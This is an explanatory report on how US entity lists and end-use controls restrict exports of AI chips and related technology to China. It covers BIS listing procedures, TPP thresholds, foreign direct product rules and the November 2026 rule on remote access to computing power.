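# Entity lists and end-use controls as tools for restricting AI technology transfer

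## What are entity lists and end-use controls?

Entity lists and end-use controls are two kinds of export controls, which are laws that determine what goods, software and know-how may go abroad and on what terms. An entity list is a published list of foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not supply specified items without a government licence. An end-use control requires a licence based on how the recipient will use an item, regardless of who the recipient is. Governments developed both mainly to keep ordinary industrial goods out of weapons programmes, since a missile plant can use the same pumps and machine tools as any other factory. The United States now uses them to limit which companies, above all Chinese ones, can obtain the chips and tools for building advanced AI.

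American rules carry unusual weight here because American companies design most of the advanced chips that run AI models, and the Asian factories that make those chips rely on American equipment and software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the rules and introduced its first broad controls on such chips in October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS described the controls' purpose as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance.

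### Four questions about a sale

BIS tells exporters that their obligations depend on five types of fact. Four concern the sale itself: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. The fifth covers other conduct, such as financing or forwarding freight for a weapons project. Each of the first four has a corresponding kind of control.

An item control depends on technical properties, such as a chip's speed, while a destination control depends on the country receiving the item. BIS usually combines the two, so that exporting a chip above a certain speed requires a licence for China but not for Germany.

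An end-user control depends on who the recipient is. The best-known example is the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may not receive specified items without a licence, but an end-user control need not name anyone. In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS reminded exporters that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is somewhere else. That requirement dates from November 2023 and applies to thousands of firms that are not on any list.

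An end-use control depends on how an item will be used. Under the US rule on supercomputers, for instance, certain fairly ordinary chips and computers need a licence if the seller knows they will go into a supercomputer in China, though they could go to a Chinese office without one.

Some of the four are much easier for a seller to comply with than others. A seller can read a chip's speed off a data sheet and the country off a shipping label. The buyer's identity is harder to establish, because a company can buy through somebody else, and the eventual use is harder still, because it lies in the future. BIS therefore ties most end-use controls to the seller's "knowledge", which the regulations define to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer knowledge if a seller chooses to ignore warning signs.

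### The American rules and their vocabulary

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS states in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) that the Act lets it keep a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten US national security and foreign policy, and restrict exports to them. The Act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement that US agencies publish a proposal and take comments before making a rule. A new control can take effect the day BIS publishes it, and exporters often learn the details at the same time as the companies it targets.

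The rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply only to items "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines that term broadly. It covers everything inside the United States, including goods in transit, and every item of American origin, wherever it is. It also covers foreign-made products if controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of their value. That share is normally 25%, but it is 10% for a few embargoed countries and zero for some chipmaking equipment bound for China. Under foreign direct product rules, the term also covers some foreign goods that contain no American parts but were made using American technology or equipment.

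BIS has the authority to require a licence for any item subject to the EAR, but being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean that an item needs one. Most American consumer goods are subject to the EAR and can go to most of the world without a licence.

A licence permits specified items to go to a specified recipient for a specified use. BIS publishes the policy that it and other departments use to judge applications. That policy may be case-by-case review, which leaves the outcome open, or a presumption of denial, under which the government refuses unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve. Many companies facing a presumption of denial do not apply.

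The regulations cover three kinds of movement:

- An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Sending a chip to China by way of Singapore is an export to China. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States also counts, as a "deemed export" to that person's country, so an American chip designer may need a licence to put a Chinese engineer on a project.
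- A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, as when a distributor in Dubai ships American servers to Shenzhen.
- An in-country transfer changes the end user or the end use within one foreign country. A Malaysian company that sells its servers to the firm next door has made one, and so has a company that keeps its servers but puts them to a different use.

Reexports and in-country transfers matter because a chip lasts for years and may change hands several times. In principle, the EAR applies to each transfer, even if the people handling the chip have no connection to the United States and don't know the rules.

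### What counts as AI technology

BIS lists the items it controls most closely on the Commerce Control List. *Definitions of Terms* divides the list into ten categories, including electronics (category 3) and computers (category 4). Each category has five groups, which are A for equipment and components, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software and E for technology. An item's control number starts with its category and group, so advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the servers that contain them under 4A090. Chipmaking tools are in the 3B entries, with related software in 3D and know-how in 3E. Chips and tools are part of the same policy, and BIS revised the rules for both in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024). "Technology" here means information for developing, producing or using an item, which an engineer can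 export by email or in conversation. An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is labelled EAR99, and usually needs a licence only because of its buyer, its intended use or an embargo on the destination country.

For chips, the main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by bit length makes chips that use different bit lengths comparable, since an operation on 16-bit numbers is roughly twice the work of one on 8-bit numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

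Nvidia's H100, the chip behind many of the AI models of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second in its fastest version. Its TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high, which relies on skipping zeros in the data, but the BIS definition excludes it. The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long.

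In October 2023, BIS set the threshold for its strictest tier of chips at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls in that tier if its performance density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a designer could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below 4,800, and let the customer wire them together. The H100 measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.

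Model weights are harder to classify. They are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has the file can run the model. In January 2025 BIS created a control entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS formally rescinded the rule, including entry 4E091, in November 2026. Closed weights held in the United States are probably still subject to the EAR as software or technology, so the end-user and end-use controls could still apply to them, but no entry on the control list now covers them specifically.

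Openly released weights generally fall outside the EAR. The regulations exempt unclassified software and technology that is "published", which the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the official online text, defines as available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Posting a file on a website open to everyone is enough. The text has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, but none for AI. The provision does not mention model weights by name, so some cases are uncertain. A developer who gives the file only to approved applicants, or forbids them to pass it on, may not have published it in this sense. In an ordinary open release, a Chinese company on the Entity List may download the weights of an American model, but even one chip to run them on may require a licence that the company has little hope of getting.

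### One chip and three buyers

Nvidia's H200 uses the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so it has the same TPP of 15,832. The rules for buying one depend on the answers to the other three questions.

A seller needs no licence to supply H200s to a German carmaker for its own data centre in Munich. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that ended the AI Diffusion Rule, removed the worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors for the same chips, because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents. According to Morrison Foerster, licences are still required for three groups of countries that raise security or weapons concerns, including Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The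 rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere.

A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an online retailer in Shanghai that is on no US list, and has some prospect of getting one. Until January 2026, the US government presumed that it would refuse. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS moved to case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS appears to have set the limit to include chips already on the market. The conditions are demanding. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Total shipments of the product to China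 and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has been on the Entity List since 2019. A seller cannot use the January policy for a sale to Huawei, because the policy applies only if no end-user or end-use control prohibits the transaction. The application is instead subject to the presumption of denial, and in practice it is denied.

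The retailer's chance of getting a licence also depends on where the chips ship from and where they are going. BIS opened case-by-case review only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. The presumption of denial applies if the same H200s ship from a warehouse in Taiwan. It also applies if the retailer wants them for a subsidiary in Frankfurt, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting a licence at home than in Germany.

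Even the German sale can require a licence because of the buyer's purpose. Under the November rule, the seller would need one if the buyer in Munich were a cloud company planning to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese firm. This requirement is new. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

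### Other American lists

News reports often call any of several US government lists a "blacklist", although the legal effects differ widely. The Entity List requires a licence for the items that each entry specifies, which for many companies means everything subject to the EAR. Five others are easily confused with it:

- The Military End-User List, also kept by BIS, names military buyers and requires a licence for a narrower set of goods, which BIS sets out in a supplement to *Part 744* of the EAR.
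- The Unverified List names parties whose trustworthiness BIS has been unable to confirm. Exporters may still supply them, but cannot use licence exceptions and must first get a signed statement from the buyer about the use of the goods.
- The Denied Persons List names people and firms, Americans among them, whose export privileges BIS has taken away, usually for breaking the rules. BIS prohibits exports to them outright.
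- The Treasury Department's sanctions list, formally the list of Specially Designated Nationals, works through money as well as goods: it freezes assets within American reach and bars Americans from almost all dealings with those on it.
- The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, known as the Section 1260H list after a provision in a 2021 defence law, mainly affects government contracts and investors' willingness to be involved.

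The Pentagon's list causes the most confusion about AI companies. The Pentagon has to identify companies that operate in the United States and support China's policy of joining military and civilian industry. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's main AI developers, along with the carmaker BYD and more than a dozen others. The listing did not put Alibaba on the Entity List or create any export licence requirement. Sellers need a licence to supply H200s to Alibaba because it has its headquarters in China, and they needed one before June too.

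## How does a firm get onto the US Entity List, and what does listing do?

In November 2026, five months after the Pentagon named Alibaba, BIS added the company's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), BIS listed Apex together with the data-centre firm Megaspeed and five others because of a "significant risk" that advanced chips would be diverted to users or uses the US government had not permitted. BIS did not say that any of the seven had diverted chips. Liang (2026) reports in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* that Alibaba denies any diversion and calls the listing "erroneous".

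### The legal test

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might pass goods on to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing are now much wider. Under section 744.11 of the EAR, BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk*, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a foreign party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. American courts use "specific and articulable facts" to describe the suspicion a police officer needs to stop someone in the street, so the standard is well short of proof.

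The regulation's five examples of such activities include supporting terrorism, supplying conventional weapons in ways contrary to US interests, and obstructing American officials checking how a buyer uses its goods. The broadest is conduct that poses enough risk of a violation that officials want to review the party's orders in advance. None of the five mentions AI, but the list is not exhaustive.

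A company can therefore be on the list without having broken any law. BIS adds in its *Entity List FAQs* (2016, updated November 2025) that the activities need not involve items subject to the EAR. The company may not be at fault either, because the regulation treats a foreign government's persistent refusal to allow checks as a risk in itself. BIS cannot use this section to list Americans.

### How the committee decides

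The decision belongs to the End-User Review Committee, whose members come from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Commerce chairs it. The regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Procedures for End-User Review Committee Entity List* reproduces, set out these steps:

1. A member agency sends the chair a proposal to add a party.
2. The chair circulates the proposal, and the committee votes within 30 days unless every member agrees to wait.
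3. A majority is enough to add the party. The committee also settles which items will need a licence and how officials will review applications.
4. An agency that dislikes the result can take it to a more senior committee, then to a cabinet-level board, and finally to the President.
5. BIS drafts the change to the list and publishes it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

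As with its other rules, BIS does not consult the public before listing a firm, but it may let shipments already in transit go ahead. It did so when it listed 36 companies in December 2022, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The procedure sets a deadline for voting but none for publishing the listing. The committee approved the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but Malay Mail (2026) reported in June 2026 that BIS had still not added it. The vote creates no duty for exporters until BIS publishes the entry. Some House Republicans think BIS is too lenient more broadly. Representative Ann Wagner introduced a bill that would let other agencies bypass BIS and make the committee vote on their proposals (Inside Trade, *House bill would allow agencies to sidestep BIS*, 2026).

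BIS can also require a licence without adding the buyer to the list. If it sees an unacceptable risk that a buyer is acting as a front for a listed company, it can notify a particular seller, without necessarily telling others, that supplying the buyer requires a licence. BIS can give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

### Getting off the list

A listed company can ask for removal by writing to the committee's chair, in English, with supporting evidence. It needs to show that it has stopped the activity and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. Every member of the committee must agree, so a single department can block a removal. Departments that support the removal can then take the case to senior bodies, which can decide without unanimity.

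The committee has 30 days to consider a removal request, but BIS reviews the request internally first, which can add time. The listing stays in force until BIS publishes the removal. If the committee refuses, the firm cannot appeal, and the reply need only state the decision and that it is final.

Few companies seem to request removal. PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* summarises a BIS paperwork estimate that assumes about 20 requests across the Entity List and the Unverified List combined, each taking 15 hours. Some succeed. In *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS removed one Chinese company, along with six aliases of another, after reviewing additional information. Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026) reports the August 2026 removal of Atempo, a Turkish firm that BIS had listed in September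 2025 as a procurement risk for Russia's defence industry.

Alibaba has said that it will "seek all legal avenues" over Apex, but American law offers few. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the statute that normally lets companies challenge an agency's decision in court as arbitrary or lacking enough evidence. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The constitutional argument is usually weak for a foreign company, which generally needs property or a presence in the United States to claim constitutional rights.

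The textile group Esquel argued that BIS had exceeded its powers by listing its spinning mill in Xinjiang over forced labour. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing because it thought Esquel was unlikely to show, as it had to, that BIS had plainly violated a clear and specific command in the Act. By contrast, ordinary court review applied to an earlier version of the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and in 2021 a judge blocked the Pentagon from enforcing its designation of the phone maker Xiaomi after finding the evidence too weak.

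The Entity List covered more than 3,400 entities in September 2025, according to the risk-data company Kharon, and the total has probably changed little since. Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* reports that BIS added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024 but made no additions between October 2025 and late June 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) counted 787 Chinese entities on the list at the end of 2023, up from 218 in 2018. That would be 23% of the September 2025 total, but the actual share by then was probably higher because Chinese companies made up most of several later batches. They were 14 of the 16 names in one of BIS's January 2025 rules, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), and 23 of the 32 additions that Kharon counted in September 2025.

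### Reading an entry

The list is a long table, sorted by country, with a row for each party. Apex's entry shows how to read one:

- The name comes first, followed by any aliases, which carry the same restrictions. Aliases matter because companies rename themselves. Koren gives the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS had to modify the entry in 2022 and again in 2024 as the company changed its name.
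- The address helps sellers recognise the company. Liang reports that Apex has its registered office at Lazada One, a Singapore building that Alibaba leases, but the restrictions would still apply if Apex moved. BIS tells sellers to ignore small differences, such as "Street" for "Road". It can also list an address by itself if many diverted goods pass through it, and then a sale to any company there can need a licence.
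- The licence requirement states which items the entry covers. For Apex it is "all items subject to the EAR". Some entries cover only items on the Commerce Control List, or only some of those. Any footnote that extends the entry to more foreign-made goods also appears in this column.
- The licence review policy tells applicants what to expect. Apex has a presumption of denial, which BIS describes as the most common policy for listed parties.
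- The last column cites the Federal Register notice, where BIS gives its reasons.

BIS can still grant licences under a presumption of denial. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* states that the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the list, most of them for Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025, for unusual situations such as closing down operations in a sanctioned country. BIS presents this as evidence that its predecessors were lax. The figures omit the number of applications, so they don't show how much of the fall came from refusals and how much from companies no longer applying. Still, the supply of licensed goods to a listed company can fall from steady to almost nothing when the administration changes.

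### What suppliers lose and what they may still sell

Listing also takes away most licence exceptions. These are standing permissions in the EAR to ship certain goods, such as low-value orders or replacement parts, without applying for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security leaves a few in place for particular parties. For example, it has allowed some listed Indian and Pakistani organisations to receive items that keep civil aircraft safe.

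The licence requirement applies if a listed company is a purchaser, intermediary, recipient or end user in the sale. An American exporter with an acceptable customer in Vietnam therefore needs a licence if a listed freight forwarder will carry the goods.

For a company like Apex, the requirement extends to goods that could otherwise be shipped almost anywhere. Exyte, an engineering group that builds chip factories, paid a $1.5 million penalty in a case involving a listed company and EAR99 items, the least sensitive class of goods. Mondaq notes that the maximum penalty was over $5 million and that Exyte had reported itself.

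Much business with a listed company remains lawful. According to the FAQs, an American company may buy goods from it, although the buyer should check that any American products among them reached the seller legally. Banks may process the listed company's payments if they are unconnected to an unlawful export. A university may do joint research with a listed institute if the partners intend to publish the results freely, because such research falls outside the EAR, but it would still need to check any equipment or unpublished data it sends. Suppliers can also sell the listed company anything that is not subject to the EAR, which could include most of a foreign supplier's products.

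### How the rules reach foreign goods

The de minimis rule is one of BIS's two main ways to bring foreign-made goods under the EAR. It covers goods whose controlled American content exceeds a set share of their value, normally 25% for goods going to China.

American content counts towards the share only if exporting it by itself to the destination country would require a licence. Ordinary American fans and cables in a computer for China therefore do not count. The calculation depends on the country rather than the customer, so the buyer's presence on the Entity List normally does not change the result.

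The share of American content matters less for chips, because the American contribution is often in the factory rather than in the product. Foreign direct product rules address this by covering the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning what someone makes immediately by using it. They also cover the output of a foreign plant if equipment essential to production is such a direct product. Testing equipment counts as essential, so a Taiwanese chip can be subject to the EAR just because its maker tested it on such equipment.

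Some foreign direct product rules depend on the item and its destination. The rule for advanced AI chips now applies worldwide. Others apply only when a particular listed company is involved, and BIS marks those companies with a numbered footnote in their entries. Three footnotes matter for chips and AI:

| Footnote | Foreign-made goods covered | Typical companies | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
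| 1 | Any product of specified US electronics, computing or telecoms technology, or of a plant that depends on it | Huawei and its affiliates | Ordinary licence exceptions remain available |
| 4 | Nearly the same, but with encryption technology added to the specified list | Chinese supercomputing and AI chip companies | No licence exceptions |
| 5 | Chipmaking equipment only, including a tool that merely contains a chip made with US technology | Chinese chip factories and toolmakers | Most shipments from countries with comparable controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands |

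Footnotes 1 and 4 cover a huge range of goods, since almost any modern chip factory uses American equipment. Footnote 5, which BIS added in December 2024, covers a narrower class of goods but requires less of a connection to the US. For some tools there is also no de minimis share, so a single controlled American chip can bring a foreign machine under US controls.

The rules under all three footnotes apply only if the seller has "knowledge" that the listed company is a party to the transaction, or that the product will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. A manufacturer may not know how its supplier's factory works, so BIS publishes a model certificate in which the supplier can declare that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to such a company. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not accept it as a substitute for the buyer's other checks.

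### A server from Malaysia

Suppose that a Malaysian manufacturer assembles a server and sells it for $40,000 to Northlake AI, an invented Chinese company. Northlake AI is on the Entity List with a licence requirement for all items subject to the EAR, a presumption of denial and a footnote 4. The server's main chip comes from a factory in Taiwan. It has a TPP of 800, far below the thresholds for advanced chips, and nobody plans to put the server in a supercomputer. The manufacturer would go through these tests:

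1. Is the server American, or will it pass through the United States? It is not and will not, so its origin and route do not make it subject to the EAR.
2. Does it contain too much controlled American content? It has American parts worth $12,000, but only $6,000 of them would need a licence for China if sold separately. The share is 6,000 ÷ 40,000 = 15%, which is below the 25% limit.
3. Does a foreign direct product rule for the item or country apply? The chip is too slow for the advanced chip rule, and the supercomputer rule does not apply either.
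4. Does a footnote rule apply? The Taiwanese factory makes the chip on American equipment, and the buyer has a footnote 4. The chip is therefore subject to the EAR.
5. Does the sale need a licence? It does, and the manufacturer can use no exception. It would have to apply to BIS in Washington and expect a refusal, although both it and its customer are in Asia.

The chip's Taiwanese seller has the same problem if it knows, when it ships the chip to Malaysia, that Northlake AI has ordered the server. The server itself may also be subject to the EAR if the Malaysian plant tests it on equipment derived from American technology. Without the footnote, and if the plant used no such equipment, the server would not be subject to the EAR, so the manufacturer could sell it to Northlake AI without a licence even though Northlake AI would still be on the Entity List.

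Now suppose the buyer is Northlake Cloud, a sister company that has the same parent but is a separate legal entity and is not on the list. BIS states in the FAQs that the restrictions on a listed company do not automatically extend to its parent, subsidiaries or sisters. The footnote rule no longer applies, so the sale needs no licence if Northlake Cloud is really buying for itself. The restrictions would still cover a branch of Northlake AI, because a branch is legally part of the company.

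The manufacturer should still be careful. BIS encourages sellers to make sure that an affiliate is truly separate and that the goods will not end up with the listed company, and a shared address is a warning sign. If Northlake Cloud hands the server to Northlake AI, it is probably breaking American law by acting as a front, and a manufacturer that ignored the signs could be liable too. The suspended Affiliates Rule would not extend the listing to Northlake Cloud, because it applies to companies that listed parties own, and an unlisted parent owns both Northlake companies.

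The buyer's identity matters much less if the server contains an H200. The manufacturer would need a licence to supply either Northlake company because both are Chinese, and would face a presumption of denial because the server ships from Malaysia. Listing makes a bigger difference for the slower server. BIS wrote in 2024 that it used the Entity List to "backstop" its country-wide chip controls by requiring licences for less advanced technology when particular Chinese companies were buying it.

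## How can a rule restrict what an AI chip is used for?

Part 744 of the EAR contains both the Entity List rules and the end-use controls. Under the end-use controls, ordinary goods need no licence until someone learns that they are meant for a forbidden purpose, and that person must then obtain one. The approach goes back to an initiative that President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990, as Western governments were learning how much ordinary industrial equipment Iraq had bought for its weapons programmes.

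A duty that depends on knowledge gives sellers a reason to stay ignorant, and the regulations try to remove that reason.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a seller counts as knowing something if the seller is aware that it is highly probable. Officials may infer this awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning them.

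BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance sets out how sellers should check what a customer will use the goods for. A seller who notices nothing suspicious may accept the customer's account of the use without investigating it. If there is a suspicious circumstance, which BIS calls a red flag, the seller must ask questions. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. Otherwise the seller should hold the goods back or take the matter to BIS. Companies must not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to avoid discussing the end use with customers.

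Some red flags apply to any trade, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers (BIS's example) or a customer who turns down routine installation and training. Squire Patton Boggs notes that BIS added more in December 2024, when it tightened the rules on chipmaking. One is a new customer whose senior managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. For data centres, BIS advised sellers in May 2025 to check that the buyer's site has enough power and cooling for the chips ordered. A buyer that can't run the chips there may well be planning to send them elsewhere.

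Prosecutors sometimes find direct evidence of what a seller knew. Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had put the university on the Entity List in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The university bought Cadence's products under an alias. According to prosecutors, a manager in China had told colleagues to use the alias in English and write the real name only in Chinese characters.

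Few cases include emails like that. A seller who asks sensible questions and gets a convincing lie has usually complied with an end-use control, even if the chips end up in a weapons laboratory.

### "Is informed" letters

Most of the end-use rules let BIS notify a seller that there is an unacceptable risk of forbidden use. Lawyers call this notice an "is informed" letter, and BIS can use the same kind of notice against front companies. Once notified, the seller needs a licence whatever it believes about its customer.

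The US government first restricted Nvidia's leading AI chips through a letter to the company. Nvidia told investors that the government had informed it on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China and Russia. The government's stated reason was the risk of military use. Six weeks later, BIS published the October 2022 rules, which imposed similar requirements on every seller.

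In April 2025 BIS used a letter to require a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip that the published thresholds allowed. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,400, to stay below the limits BIS set in October 2023. The government told Nvidia that it was requiring the licence because customers might put the chip in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for inventory and purchase commitments. In May BIS sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software that stopped their sales to China, but it withdrew those letters in early July.

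Letters are fast and precise, which makes them useful when officials have intelligence about one customer. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor without one can lawfully make the same sale. The public may not learn of the restriction unless the recipient has to tell its shareholders.

### The forbidden uses

The oldest end-use controls cover weapons of mass destruction (nuclear explosives and chemical and biological weapons) and the missiles and drones that could deliver them. They apply to every item subject to the EAR, so even an ordinary office computer needs a licence if the seller knows that someone will use it to design missiles.

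The control on military end uses covers fewer goods. For China and a few other countries it applies to a list of less sensitive items, including many ordinary chips and computers, that would not otherwise need a licence. A military end use includes anything that supports the development, production, operation or repair of military equipment. The rule also covers military end users, who include the armed forces, the national police and companies whose activities support military end uses. Covering users matters for AI because an army is a military end user whatever it does with a language model, even if the model only drafts paperwork and would probably not count as military equipment.

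Since 2021 a separate rule has covered military intelligence. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knows that the item will support an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed forces of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS applies a presumption of denial to licence applications under both this rule and the military rule.

In October 2022 BIS added supercomputers to its end-use controls, the first time it had based such a control on the size of a machine. The rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of about 400 server racks. BIS first applied the rule to China and extended it in 2023 to Macau and the rest of Country Group D:5.

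The supercomputer rule has the most effect on chips that are too slow for the chip-specific rules. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 4,500 of them in one hall would count as a supercomputer. A distributor who sells 200 at a time to several customers may not know that the chips will end up in the same hall. The letter of April 2025 solved that problem for the H20 by requiring a licence for every sale to China, whatever the quantity.

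End-use controls can also restrict people's work. Under section 744.6, "US persons" need a licence to support weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence, even if every item involved is foreign and outside the EAR. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, American companies, and anyone in the United States. Support includes servicing, financing, transporting and any employment the person knows may assist the forbidden use. In October 2022 BIS extended the rule to work that helps Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some American engineers stopped working at those factories within days. BIS expanded these restrictions again in December 2024, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*.

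### Training a model for somebody else

Training complicates these rules because the owner of the chips may have nothing to do with the finished model. A data-centre company in Malaysia can train a model for a customer in Beijing, who can then supply it to somebody else. BIS addressed such arrangements in a policy statement on 13 May 2025. It warned that training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country could require a licence if there was knowledge that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The statement applied this to three situations:

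- A supplier sells advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train such a model.
- A provider that obtained its chips lawfully starts using them to train such a model, which counts as an in-country transfer because the end use has changed.
- An American person or company assists with the training.

The statement explained existing rules and did not create a new one. 황 (2026) points out in *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* that licence requirements already covered AI training for certain military and intelligence purposes, but that the remote supply of computing power by foreign operators remained a gap. A Chinese company could rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to train a commercial chatbot without anyone needing a licence.

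The May 2025 guidance may rarely apply. The provider would need to know that its customer was training a model and what the model would ultimately be used for, which the customer may not have decided. A general-purpose model can also be adapted for military use long after it is trained. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army's main research academy had adapted an openly released Meta model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta had trained the model for general use, so an inquiry into the purpose of the training would not have revealed this later use.

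### How cloud computing escaped the rules

BIS created the gap for cloud computing in a January 2009 advisory opinion, which put such services outside the EAR because the provider sent the customer no equipment, software or technology. It reaffirmed this position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS also did not treat foreigners' remote use of software on American servers as an export, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

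The reasoning made sense when the main concern was that a foreign government might take equipment apart or install it in a weapons plant, neither of which a customer can do with a rented chip. For AI, the calculations matter more than the hardware, and a model trained on rented chips is as good as one trained on chips the developer owns.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that BIS's enforcement arm was compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips, although the practice was legal. Commerce had already shelved its own draft rules, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand. A rule appeared in November, and BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported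 that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had never seen a BIS rule that another body wrote.

### What section 744.24 requires

The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, adds section 744.24 to the EAR. A seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

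The licence requirement still applies to shipping or transferring chips, and the rental is the forbidden end use. BIS did not declare cloud computing itself to be an export. A seller to a Malaysian data centre already had to ask whether the chips might leave for China, and now must also ask who will use them in Malaysia.

Morrison Foerster explains that the control covers most of the advanced chips in entry 3A090 and the servers in 4A090, along with certain related products, software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately. There is no de minimis exemption, so an American chip remains covered after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, even if the chip makes up only a small share of the server's value.

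Access can be indirect. If a Singaporean company rents chips from a Malaysian data centre and sublets them to a company in Shenzhen, the data centre is still providing computing power to the Shenzhen company.

The 12,000,000 limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, a provider might rent a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 across the strait in Batam. Each group's aggregate TPP is 6,332,800, below the limit. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP of 12,665,600 exceeds the limit and the provider needs a licence.

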